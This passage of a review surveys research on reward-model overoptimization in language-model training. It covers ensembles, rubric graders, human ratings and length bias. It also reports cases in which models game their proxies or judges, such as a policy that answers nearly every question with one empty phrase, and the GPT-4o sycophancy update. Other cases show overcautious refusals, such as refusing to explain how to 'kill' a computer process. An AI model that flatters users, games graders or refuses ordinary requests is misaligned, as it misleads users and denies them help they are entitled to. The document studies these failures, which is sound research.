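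Two features of the experiment limit its practical use. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Part of the measured benefit of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts. A developer who wants to set a KL budget also needs a value for p. Every response to the 128 test prompts was new to the proxy, so in practice p has to represent how well a reward model generalizes from one prompt to another, and the formula gives no way to measure that. Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences and with actual policy training for future work.

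### Curves that don't rise first

The gold reward often rises and then falls as n grows, but not always. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on datasets of 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% label noise, and applied best-of-n to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. The rise and fall was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data. But with some proxies the gold reward fell from the start, and with others it stayed flat or fell at first and then rose at large n.

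An immediate fall in quality is surprising when the proxy is better than chance. If the proxy picks the better of two responses more than half the time, best-of-2 can lower average quality only if the proxy's wrong choices lose more quality, on average, than its right choices gain. Optimizing against a fairly accurate proxy can therefore still be harmful.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a hand-written proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50% (chance level) to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped giving answers in the required format. The proxy favored responses longer than the 256-token limit allowed, so responses grew until they filled the limit and left no room for the answer line at the end.

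The true reward that Sahoo and Shenk tracked during training hardly changed, because it gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the evaluation questions, it fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03 while the model's accuracy collapsed. The way the true reward scores missing answers can therefore affect how severe a failure looks.

### Ensembles of reward models

Different reward models should make different errors, so one remedy is to train several and distrust responses that they score differently. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

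Suppose that four of the models give a response a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, while all five give another response 1.5:

| Rule | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The plain average favors the first response because of one model's error, and the other two rules favor the second.

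Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design with open models, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with up to 1.3 billion. They also tested a version with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result for a single reward model. The gold reward did not decline under either of the two cautious rules up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, but it did decline under the plain average when the labels were noisy.

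These percentages compare results at the largest n, where the single models had already passed their peaks. A developer who stopped optimizing against a single model at its peak would gain less from switching to an ensemble. The ensembles showed no decline up to 8.4 nats, the end of the tested range, but a later peak would still be consistent with the persistence prediction.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test, with runs of up to 150 nats. The cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it within the 3,000 training steps, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced gold reward.

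*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall in gold reward with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. It also tested an ensemble that uses less compute, in which three small output layers share the rest of a single reward model. This ensemble reached about the same gold reward as one made of three separate models.

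In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion about ensembles. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained language model would share its mistakes. To test this, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned five reward models from each. They trained the reward models on human comparisons instead of labels from a gold model, and used a larger reward model as the judge.

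On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with an average single reward model beat the initial policy 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% with an ensemble of reward models that shared their pretraining and 90% with an ensemble of separately pretrained models. Using the separately pretrained ensemble instead of a single model therefore cut the loss rate by about a third.

In reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with the diverse ensembles, where it happened only when the reward models were the smallest ones. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a second judge, a general language model that had not seen the preference data. Its scores fell more than the first judge's, which would be expected if a judge trained on the same comparisons as the proxy shares some of its errors.

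They also identified five changes in the policies' outputs that ensembles didn't prevent:

- When they trained for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- When they trained for summary quality, summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
- When they trained for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

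All the reward models in each ensemble scored these changes favorably, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect on them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggested that optimization moves the policy far from the training data, into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The two studies are compatible. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a single gold model, and many of a small proxy's errors in predicting those labels may be accidental, which an ensemble can detect. Human comparisons can also contain a slight preference for features such as copied text, which every member of the ensemble learns and training then amplifies. Ensembles address accidental errors but not shared ones, so their results support the persistence prediction only for errors that the members share.

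### Fresh comparisons and hedging

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons in repeated rounds. Wolf and colleagues studied whether this resolves overoptimization or only delays it. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, using comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round.

In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, though a negative score isn't necessarily worse than the initial policy's. After four rounds, policies restarted from the original fine-tuned model in each round kept a positive score at those distances. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats.

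Part of that advantage comes from having more data, since the fourth reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first. But reward models that used only the latest comparisons also did much better than the first, even though they had no more data. Fresh comparisons therefore help for reasons other than their number.

The four rounds didn't eliminate overoptimization, however, and average scores hid some of what remained. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards instead of their averages, the two distributions diverged again at high KL in every round. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the remaining overoptimization would eventually disappear, but the slower gains after the third suggest that more rounds of the same kind would not remove it quickly.

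Hedging leaves the proxy unchanged but optimizes it less. Khalaf and colleagues' main version, soft best-of-n, draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). When λ is 0, every response is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If λ is 2 and the two responses drawn have proxy scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the first is picked 73% of the time.

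They choose λ, or n itself, by finding where the true reward stops rising. This requires a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a judge too expensive to use on every response. In a synthetic test on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of responses. From about n = 50, hedging raised expected true reward by about 10% compared with ordinary best-of-n. With learned proxies, hedging reached the same peak true reward as the best choice of n and stayed close to it as n grew.

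Hedging therefore prevents the decline without raising the peak. Where the proxy was harmful from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy. The calibration is specific to a particular policy and proxy, so a developer who changes either would need new true scores. Hedging is a weak test of whether overoptimization persists, because it works by limiting optimization.

### Whether accuracy predicts robustness

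Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it picks the preferred answer. If accuracy predicted how well a reward model withstands optimization, they could avoid much of the overoptimization by choosing the top model on a benchmark.

Wen and colleagues found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and its strength depended considerably on how they measured accuracy. Among models of the same size trained with DPO or its variants, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the accuracy of a policy's implicit reward and the policy's win rate.

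Eisenstein and colleagues found that similarly accurate reward models can disagree about which summary is best. Their 25 largest reward models for Reddit summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two models with separate pretraining scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the highest score to different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement because it moved the policy toward summaries that its own reward model scored highly.

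One reason is that benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed, diverse set of answers, whereas in RLHF the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. High accuracy on the benchmark's answers may therefore be a misleading guide to accuracy on the policy's answers. The mismatch would tend to grow during training, as the policy's answers become less like those it began with.

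Benchmark scores can also hide sensitivity to details that shouldn't matter. The best reward models score 95% or more on RewardBench, a standard test. *reWordBench* (2025) altered RewardBench's questions and answers in ways that shouldn't change the correct ranking, such as paraphrasing them. The paper's remedy, training reward models to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase, also made them more robust to other kinds of alteration. reWordBench is a more demanding test than ordinary accuracy, but its alterations are fixed in advance, while an optimizer keeps searching for new ones.

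### Rubrics and language-model judges

Many developers now replace the reward model with a language model that grades each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first two, it earns 0.8. A rubric makes the objective easier to inspect than a single score, but it is still a proxy for answer quality.

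Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. They used either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit, and calculated the weighted share that all three reference judges rejected:

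| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with reference judges before training | New credits that all three judges rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Here accuracy did predict robustness. The graders differed greatly in accuracy, and Mahmoud and colleagues measured that difference on answers from the model they were about to train. Those conditions are more favorable to accuracy as a predictor than a comparison of similar reward models on a general benchmark.

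With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the reference judges' reward leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, though it was still well above its starting point. With the strong grader, the score was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with the weak grader on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At both sizes, as at the original size, the share of rejected credits began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. This result, like Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes, is evidence against the claim that a larger model does more damage when optimized against the same proxy.

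The kinds of error hardly changed during training. In about a third of cases, the grader credited an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another third, it credited something the answer only implied, and in the rest it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The strong grader made about one-seventh as many errors as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions. The policy seems to have exploited existing weaknesses more, rather than finding a new and more damaging kind.

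*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measured a similar pattern using a cheap judge for training and a stronger judge, twenty times as expensive, for evaluation every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench questions, the gap between their scores widened from 29% to as much as 44%. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. A consistently too strict judge would lower the whole curve by a constant and couldn't cause this decline. According to the paper, a judge whose errors change as the policy changes could still cause it.

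*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed produced meaningfully different policies. It proposes training with several judges and including their disagreement in the reward, much as Coste and colleagues did with reward models.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without a stronger judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same answers would have been without it. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Within each run, it correlated closely with the reference judges' reward (0.91 to 0.97), and its best point fell within 100 training steps of that reward's peak. A developer could therefore use this measure, unlike the training reward, to decide when to stop training.

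It measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it would not reveal a fault in the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues found such a fault even with the strong grader. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but strong judges who assessed the answers without it preferred the model from before training. The gains were mainly in completeness, because many criteria are met by mentioning something, and longer answers with more claims meet more of them. Factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. Judged without the rubric, the model was worse after training than before. This matches the severity prediction, and it happened even though the better grader had removed most of the errors in applying the rubric.

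## Measurements with human raters and in deployed systems

Nearly all the curves described so far use a model as the judge. Human ratings are more direct evidence of what people prefer, but most published ratings cover only mild optimization. The main exception dates from 2020, two years before Gao and colleagues' study.

### A reward model at odds with its raters

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a policy against their reward model before the model's scores became useless. They used an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and optimized several policies against it, each with a different KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, which Reddit users had written for their own posts.

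The labelers judged that light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, their preference for the policy's summaries fell, although the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. Eventually, policies with higher reward-model scores tended to write summaries the labelers liked less, an anti-correlation that independent normal noise can't produce.

The overoptimized summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published come from a policy about 250 nats from the initial one. The two policies behind their main results had moved only 14 and 18 nats. None of the early reward model's training data came from a policy more than 3.2 nats from its starting point.

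In one post's reference summary, the writer is 28, lives in San Jose and would like to learn gymnastics. The overoptimized summary begins, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It then describes harm to his fitness and ends with an obscene plea for change. The overoptimized summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent follow nearly the same template, in which someone stubbornly does something, often despite a reasonable compromise, and the writer lists the harmful effects, swears and begs for help.

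The begging may have arisen because the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that ask for advice. About two-thirds of the posts in the dataset concern relationships, and many of them ask for advice. Stiennon and colleagues tested their later reward models by adding "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't looking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the altered summary higher 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about 25% of the time. If the early reward model had the same bias, a plea for help would raise a summary's score without improving the summary, which is an example of causal Goodhart.

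Stiennon and colleagues say these summaries are long and low in quality but still reflect the rough gist of each post. Most of them do, but in one exception the reference summary describes a girlfriend who covers her tracks online, while the overoptimized version accuses her of snooping. The initial policy wrote ordinary English, so the overoptimized summaries look clearly worse than the ones it would have written. That supports the weaker form of the severity prediction, in which quality ends below its starting point.

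The samples don't support the stronger form, in which the loss has no limit. The summaries probably kept the gist because the reward model was still accurate about it. In another test, the later reward models scored a post's own title higher than a random title at least 97% of the time, so a summary of the wrong subject would have scored badly. Optimization ruined qualities that the reward model scored inaccurately, such as style, but mostly preserved the subject matter.

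### Optimizing a cruder metric

Stiennon and colleagues also used human raters to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older metric that measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. They ran best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, against ROUGE and each of three reward models. The rate of human preference peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, when they optimized ROUGE than when they optimized any of the reward models. Best-of-2,048 corresponds to only 6.6 nats, so optimizing a crude proxy can lower human preference even when the optimization is mild by the standards of reinforcement learning.

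The metrics also became less useful for choosing between two summaries by the same policy. The table shows how often each agreed with a labeler:

| Policy that wrote both summaries | ROUGE | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | Another labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 57.7% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Trained with RLHF, 6.7 billion | 49.9% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

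On summaries from the RLHF policy, ROUGE predicted the labelers' preferences no better than chance. The reward model also became less accurate, as Strathern's version of Goodhart's law would predict. But the labelers also agreed with one another less often, perhaps because the summaries were closer in quality. The reward model's drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the policy had learned to exploit it.

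### Human ratings under milder optimization

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports the human ratings behind the comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning in OpenAI's post. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. They preferred the model after reinforcement learning to the same model before it 58% of the time. These rates correspond to Bradley-Terry score gains of 0.75 and 0.32. Combining the methods was hardly better than best-of-n alone, possibly because both exploit the same reward model.

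Nakano and colleagues also trained a second reward model on separate comparisons. They found that it predicted human preferences well for best-of-n but not for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have given weaker results because the original reward model was trained mostly on answers from the supervised model and best-of-n. To decide when to stop training their largest model, they compared a few KL budgets using human ratings and stopped at about 12 nats.

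Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used both a second reward model and people as judges. They split Anthropic's comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the held-out one did. This supports the gap prediction, and the true gap may be larger than the measured one because the two reward models can share mistakes.

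Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk with snapshots of the policy from different points in training and choose between two replies at each turn. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. The ratings improved considerably during training, but by much less than the reward model had predicted.

Part of that shortfall came from a difference in the conversations rather than from exploitation. During training, the reward model had scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, whereas the snapshots under test wrote every reply in the crowdworkers' conversations. When Bai and colleagues used the reward model to score those conversations, much of the discrepancy disappeared.

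Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate best-of-n responses for n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, and larger values of n clearly did better. Like Nakano and colleagues, they stopped at 64 samples, or 3.2 nats, so neither experiment shows whether human ratings would fall at larger n.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a paper on simulating human feedback, found that win rates with human raters rose with proxy reward up to a point and then fell. The decline disappeared when GPT-4 supplied the preferences instead of people. Best-of-1,024 then looked much better than PPO, in sharp contrast to the human results. The simulation reproduced the decline only when it varied the simulated annotators and added random noise to their choices.

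*AlpacaFarm* proposes as an explanation that human raters disagree with one another and with themselves, which makes the reward model worse. This fits later experiments by Coste et al. and Khalaf et al., who saw stronger overoptimization when they flipped some of the labels. Experiments with clean labels, including those of Gao et al., may therefore show less overoptimization than human data would produce.

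### Few human-rated curves since

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that use human ratings at several strengths of optimization are hard to find. In place of human labelers, Wolf and colleagues used a gold reward model, and *RePO* (2025), a paper on a new method of preference training, used GPT-4's choices.

A partial exception is Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated, and calculated how the average rating would change if texts with a high proxy score became more common. In some tests the proxy was a single rater and the other raters supplied the true score. In terms of the distance d, their prediction is

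gain ≈ Ad + Bd²

A = √2 × average of JZ

B = average of JZ² − ⅔ × (average of JZ) × (average of Z³)

J is a text's human rating minus the average rating, and Z is its proxy score in standard deviations from the mean. A is larger when the proxy and the raters agree more closely, and a negative B means the gains begin to level off. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the curve for the rest. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using A alone.

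This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with A as α and −B as β. The derivation shows that a smooth curve starts out with this form when optimization multiplies each text's probability by e^(λ × proxy score). It doesn't explain why the formula worked for best-of-n up to 10 nats.

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction only up to 0.1 nats, which is less optimization than best-of-2 (0.19 nats). Such a test can reveal little about a later decline. In an invented example where Z is normal and J = Z − 0.2(Z² − 1), A is 1.41, B is −0.4, and the average rating peaks at 3.1 nats. At 0.1 nats, the bend in the curve reduces the gain by only 9%. Choi and colleagues therefore warn against reading a negative B as a prediction of collapse. They also trained a model with DPO, which achieved about half the gain of the idealized reweighting at the same KL divergence, but a reward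 model, not people, scored that test.

### How much of the improvement is length

Length is the easiest of a reward model's biases to measure. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies that wrote longer summaries than the references, so they estimated what labelers would have chosen had the lengths been equal. They fitted a model that predicts a labeler's choice from the policies that wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero removes the estimated effect of length.

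Correcting for length lowered the labelers' preference for the RLHF summaries over the references by about 5 percentage points. They still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the references about 65% of the time. Length explained only about a third of that policy's advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

*AutoRule* (2025), a paper on rewards made from explicit rules, cites an experiment in which PPO with response length as the only reward performed about as well as PPO with a learned reward model. In that setting, the learned reward model seems to have added little beyond what rewarding length achieved.

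People also prefer longer summaries, partly because they can cover more. For news articles, labelers gave the first three sentences of the article an average score of 6.23 out of 7, against 5.54 for the reference summary, which was shorter; the three sentences were about 50% longer. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the article sentences would have scored 5.68 at the same length as the references, so length accounted for about 80% of the difference. A reward model that favors longer summaries therefore partly reflects its raters' preferences. But it favors length too strongly when an edit makes a summary both shorter and better, and readers may not share the raters' preference for length.

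### Overcaution and flattery

People have usually discovered reward problems in working assistants by noticing odd behavior rather than by measuring overoptimization curves. Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, the policies told users who expressed the slightest displeasure to seek therapy. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range.

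Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness and underoptimized for helpfulness. They attributed this to their data collection. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. The assistant could therefore easily learn to refuse, but had difficulty learning to reply any better than that. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

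Some released models had similar faults. Lambert gives examples from 2023 in which Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, apparently because of that word. Users called this "too much RLHF". Lambert thinks that was inaccurate, because the developers' data guidelines set the balance between safety and other abilities, and system prompts also affected the replies.

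The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Lambert describes an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

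The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the new reward. It described its explanation as an early assessment.

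Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's behavior gave favorable results, but none of them tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal.

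The case shows that changing the reward can make a deployed model worse while the usual measurements look good. It provides little evidence about the shape of overoptimization curves, because OpenAI changed the proxy instead of optimizing the same one harder, and it published no scores from different stages of training. The change seemed sudden to users because OpenAI replaced one model with another. In remarks reprinted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the 2020 summarization study who had since left OpenAI, called it risky to include thumbs-up ratings at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

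### Raters as a proxy

The GPT-4o update also shows why human approval can't simply be treated as ground truth. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone can enjoy a flattering reply and be worse off for acting on it, but a rating given right after the reply reflects only the enjoyment.

Some of the error in ratings is random, and averaging reduces it. On comparisons with enough ratings, a single labeler agreed with Stiennon and colleagues 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three labelers did so 77% of the time. Bai and colleagues supervised their crowdworkers less closely and found that they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

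Averaging ratings doesn't remove errors that raters share. Stiennon and colleagues describe an example from a 2019 project in which Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarize from human feedback. The labelers preferred summaries that copied sentences from the text, and the policy learned to copy extensively. The labelers rated its summaries highly, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. A curve based on those labelers' ratings would have overstated the improvement. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback.

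Raters also miss mistakes that take effort to find. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Because labelers struggled to spot subtle fabrications, Nakano and colleagues had WebGPT quote sources for its claims. This made checking easier, but it also rewarded the model for choosing sources that labelers would find convincing, even if they misrepresented the evidence as a whole. Nakano and colleagues expected this problem to get worse with more capable models.

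Ratings can rise while quality falls if raters miss errors. Suppose that a true claim adds 1 point to an answer's value and a false one subtracts 3, and that raters catch one false claim in five and accept the rest as true. A policy learns to add ten claims to each answer, half of them false. The true value changes by 5 − 15, or −10. The raters credit nine claims and penalize one, so their score changes by 9 − 3, or +6. A reward model that predicted these raters perfectly would also give the policy a higher score for adding these claims, and a plot of its scores against the human ratings would show no gap.

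A decline in human ratings is thus stronger evidence of a change in quality than a rise is. Labelers who gave the overoptimized summaries low ratings were reacting to faults that anyone could see, and they could check each summary by reading one short post. When answers are hard to check, steady or rising ratings are less informative, because the policy may have become more helpful or only more convincing.

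## Abrupt failures and searches for extreme errors

Most declines measured so far are gradual, consistent with the smooth formulas in the 2022 scaling study. The best evidence for sudden and severe failure comes from small control tasks with hand-written rewards and from training runs in which a language model grades the answers.

### Sharp drops with hand-written proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained neural networks in four simulated environments: highway traffic, the public response to COVID, diabetes treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They designed nine proxy rewards, each of which left out part of the true reward, measured it badly or gave it the wrong weight. They trained each network on a proxy and scored it with the true reward. Their main measure of capability was network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to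 10,000.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
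| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine settings, and in four of those it dropped sharply at a particular network size. Pan and colleagues call such a drop a phase transition because the network's behavior changes qualitatively at the same size.

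In one traffic setting, the network drives a car that has to join a highway from a ramp. Smaller networks merge and slow the other cars a little. Larger ones stop on the ramp and never merge. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 travel at 20 meters per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 travel at 22, and the average speed, counting the stopped car as zero, is 20.9. This average is the proxy, and it improves by 4.5% even though the passenger on the ramp never arrives. A car either merges or doesn't, which may be why the loss is so sudden.

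The other declines are less obviously failures. In the COVID setting, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. True reward fell because it included the political damage from restricting people before they could see many cases. In the diabetes setting, larger networks lowered the patient's risk, but the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. Many patients would prefer that treatment, so how bad the decline is depends on what the experimenters chose as the true reward.

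Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways:

- Training time: in Riverraid, true reward at first rose with the proxy but fell with longer training.
- Action resolution: they rounded the traffic network's accelerations more or less coarsely. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
- Observation noise: more random testing for COVID gave the network better information. True reward fell slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy.

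The four phase transitions all come from comparing networks of different sizes. A benchmark that Pan and colleagues built from such networks contains only 10 to 23 per setting. With so few networks across such a wide range of sizes, a steep but continuous decline could look like a jump.

They concluded that extrapolating trends isn't enough to make a system safe, since results from the smaller networks gave little warning of the failures. They also tested whether someone who couldn't see the true reward could spot a bad network by comparing its actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector they tried did poorly on at least one task, where it rated a problematic network as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

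These results support the capability prediction, whereas Gao and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues found that larger language models did no more damage than smaller ones when optimized against the same proxy. One possible reason is that Pan and colleagues' networks learned their tasks from scratch, so size limited which strategies they could find, while a language model can already write many kinds of answer before optimization starts. Pan and colleagues' proxies were also short formulas with a deliberate fault, not reward models learned from comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that phase transitions can happen, but not how often a learned reward model would cause one.

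A more recent experiment with language models found another kind of boundary, which was sharp except for one run. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) studied hand-written rewards that encourage shorter reasoning. It counted a run as collapsed if reasoning became very short and accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. Every setting with a positive length-penalty coefficient collapsed, however small the coefficient. One run with the coefficient at zero also collapsed. Larger coefficients usually shortened the reasoning faster, but collapse didn't always come sooner.

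### Measuring the tails of reward models

The theorem on heavy-tailed rewards applies only if some very rare answers have enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues looked for such scores in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Two reward models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The larger model's scores on the chat model's text were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores on random tokens. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because an outlier suggested a heavy tail but another statistic was consistent with a light one. The chat model's text is better evidence about RLHF, which starts from a policy that writes sentences.

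Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for inputs with the highest possible score. The best one they found scored 2.24, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it, with a log-probability of about −1,340. Consider a policy that writes this input 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the chat model. Its KL divergence from the chat model is about

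0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

and Kwa and colleagues put the gain in average reward at about 0.026. (The subtraction they print gives 0.019, and 0.026 is correct only if the chat model's average reward is −0.33 instead of 0.33.) Either figure is tiny. Best-of-n sampling with the same KL divergence could choose from about 1.7 million answers. For this input to earn even one unit of reward per nat, its score would have to be above 1,300.

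The search therefore found nothing that a policy could exploit in the way the theorem describes. But it covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find heavier tails. They also measured scores, not errors. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, but such an error can still cause a decline if it depends on the answer's true value.

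The sample sizes are another limitation. An error that affects one answer in 50,000 has a 73% chance of never appearing among 16,000 samples. A training run that draws 120,000 answers from the same distribution has a 91% chance of producing it at least once, and training can then make it more common.

Future rewards might also have heavier tails than the rewards from these two models. Capping the reward would remove the problem, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it can create another. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

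### A collapse under a yes-or-no judge

One of the most complete collapses on record happened with a reward that could only be 0 or 1 and therefore had no tail. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, with four answers to each. A 72-billion-parameter language model compared every answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no. During a single pass through the questions, about 234 batches, the policy's answers shrank sharply to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged, despite a small KL penalty.

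Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with the same short, empty phrase and nearly all the rest with similar phrases. The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct. The policy no longer answered questions, which made it worse than the one it started from, so this run supports the predictions of both severity and abruptness.

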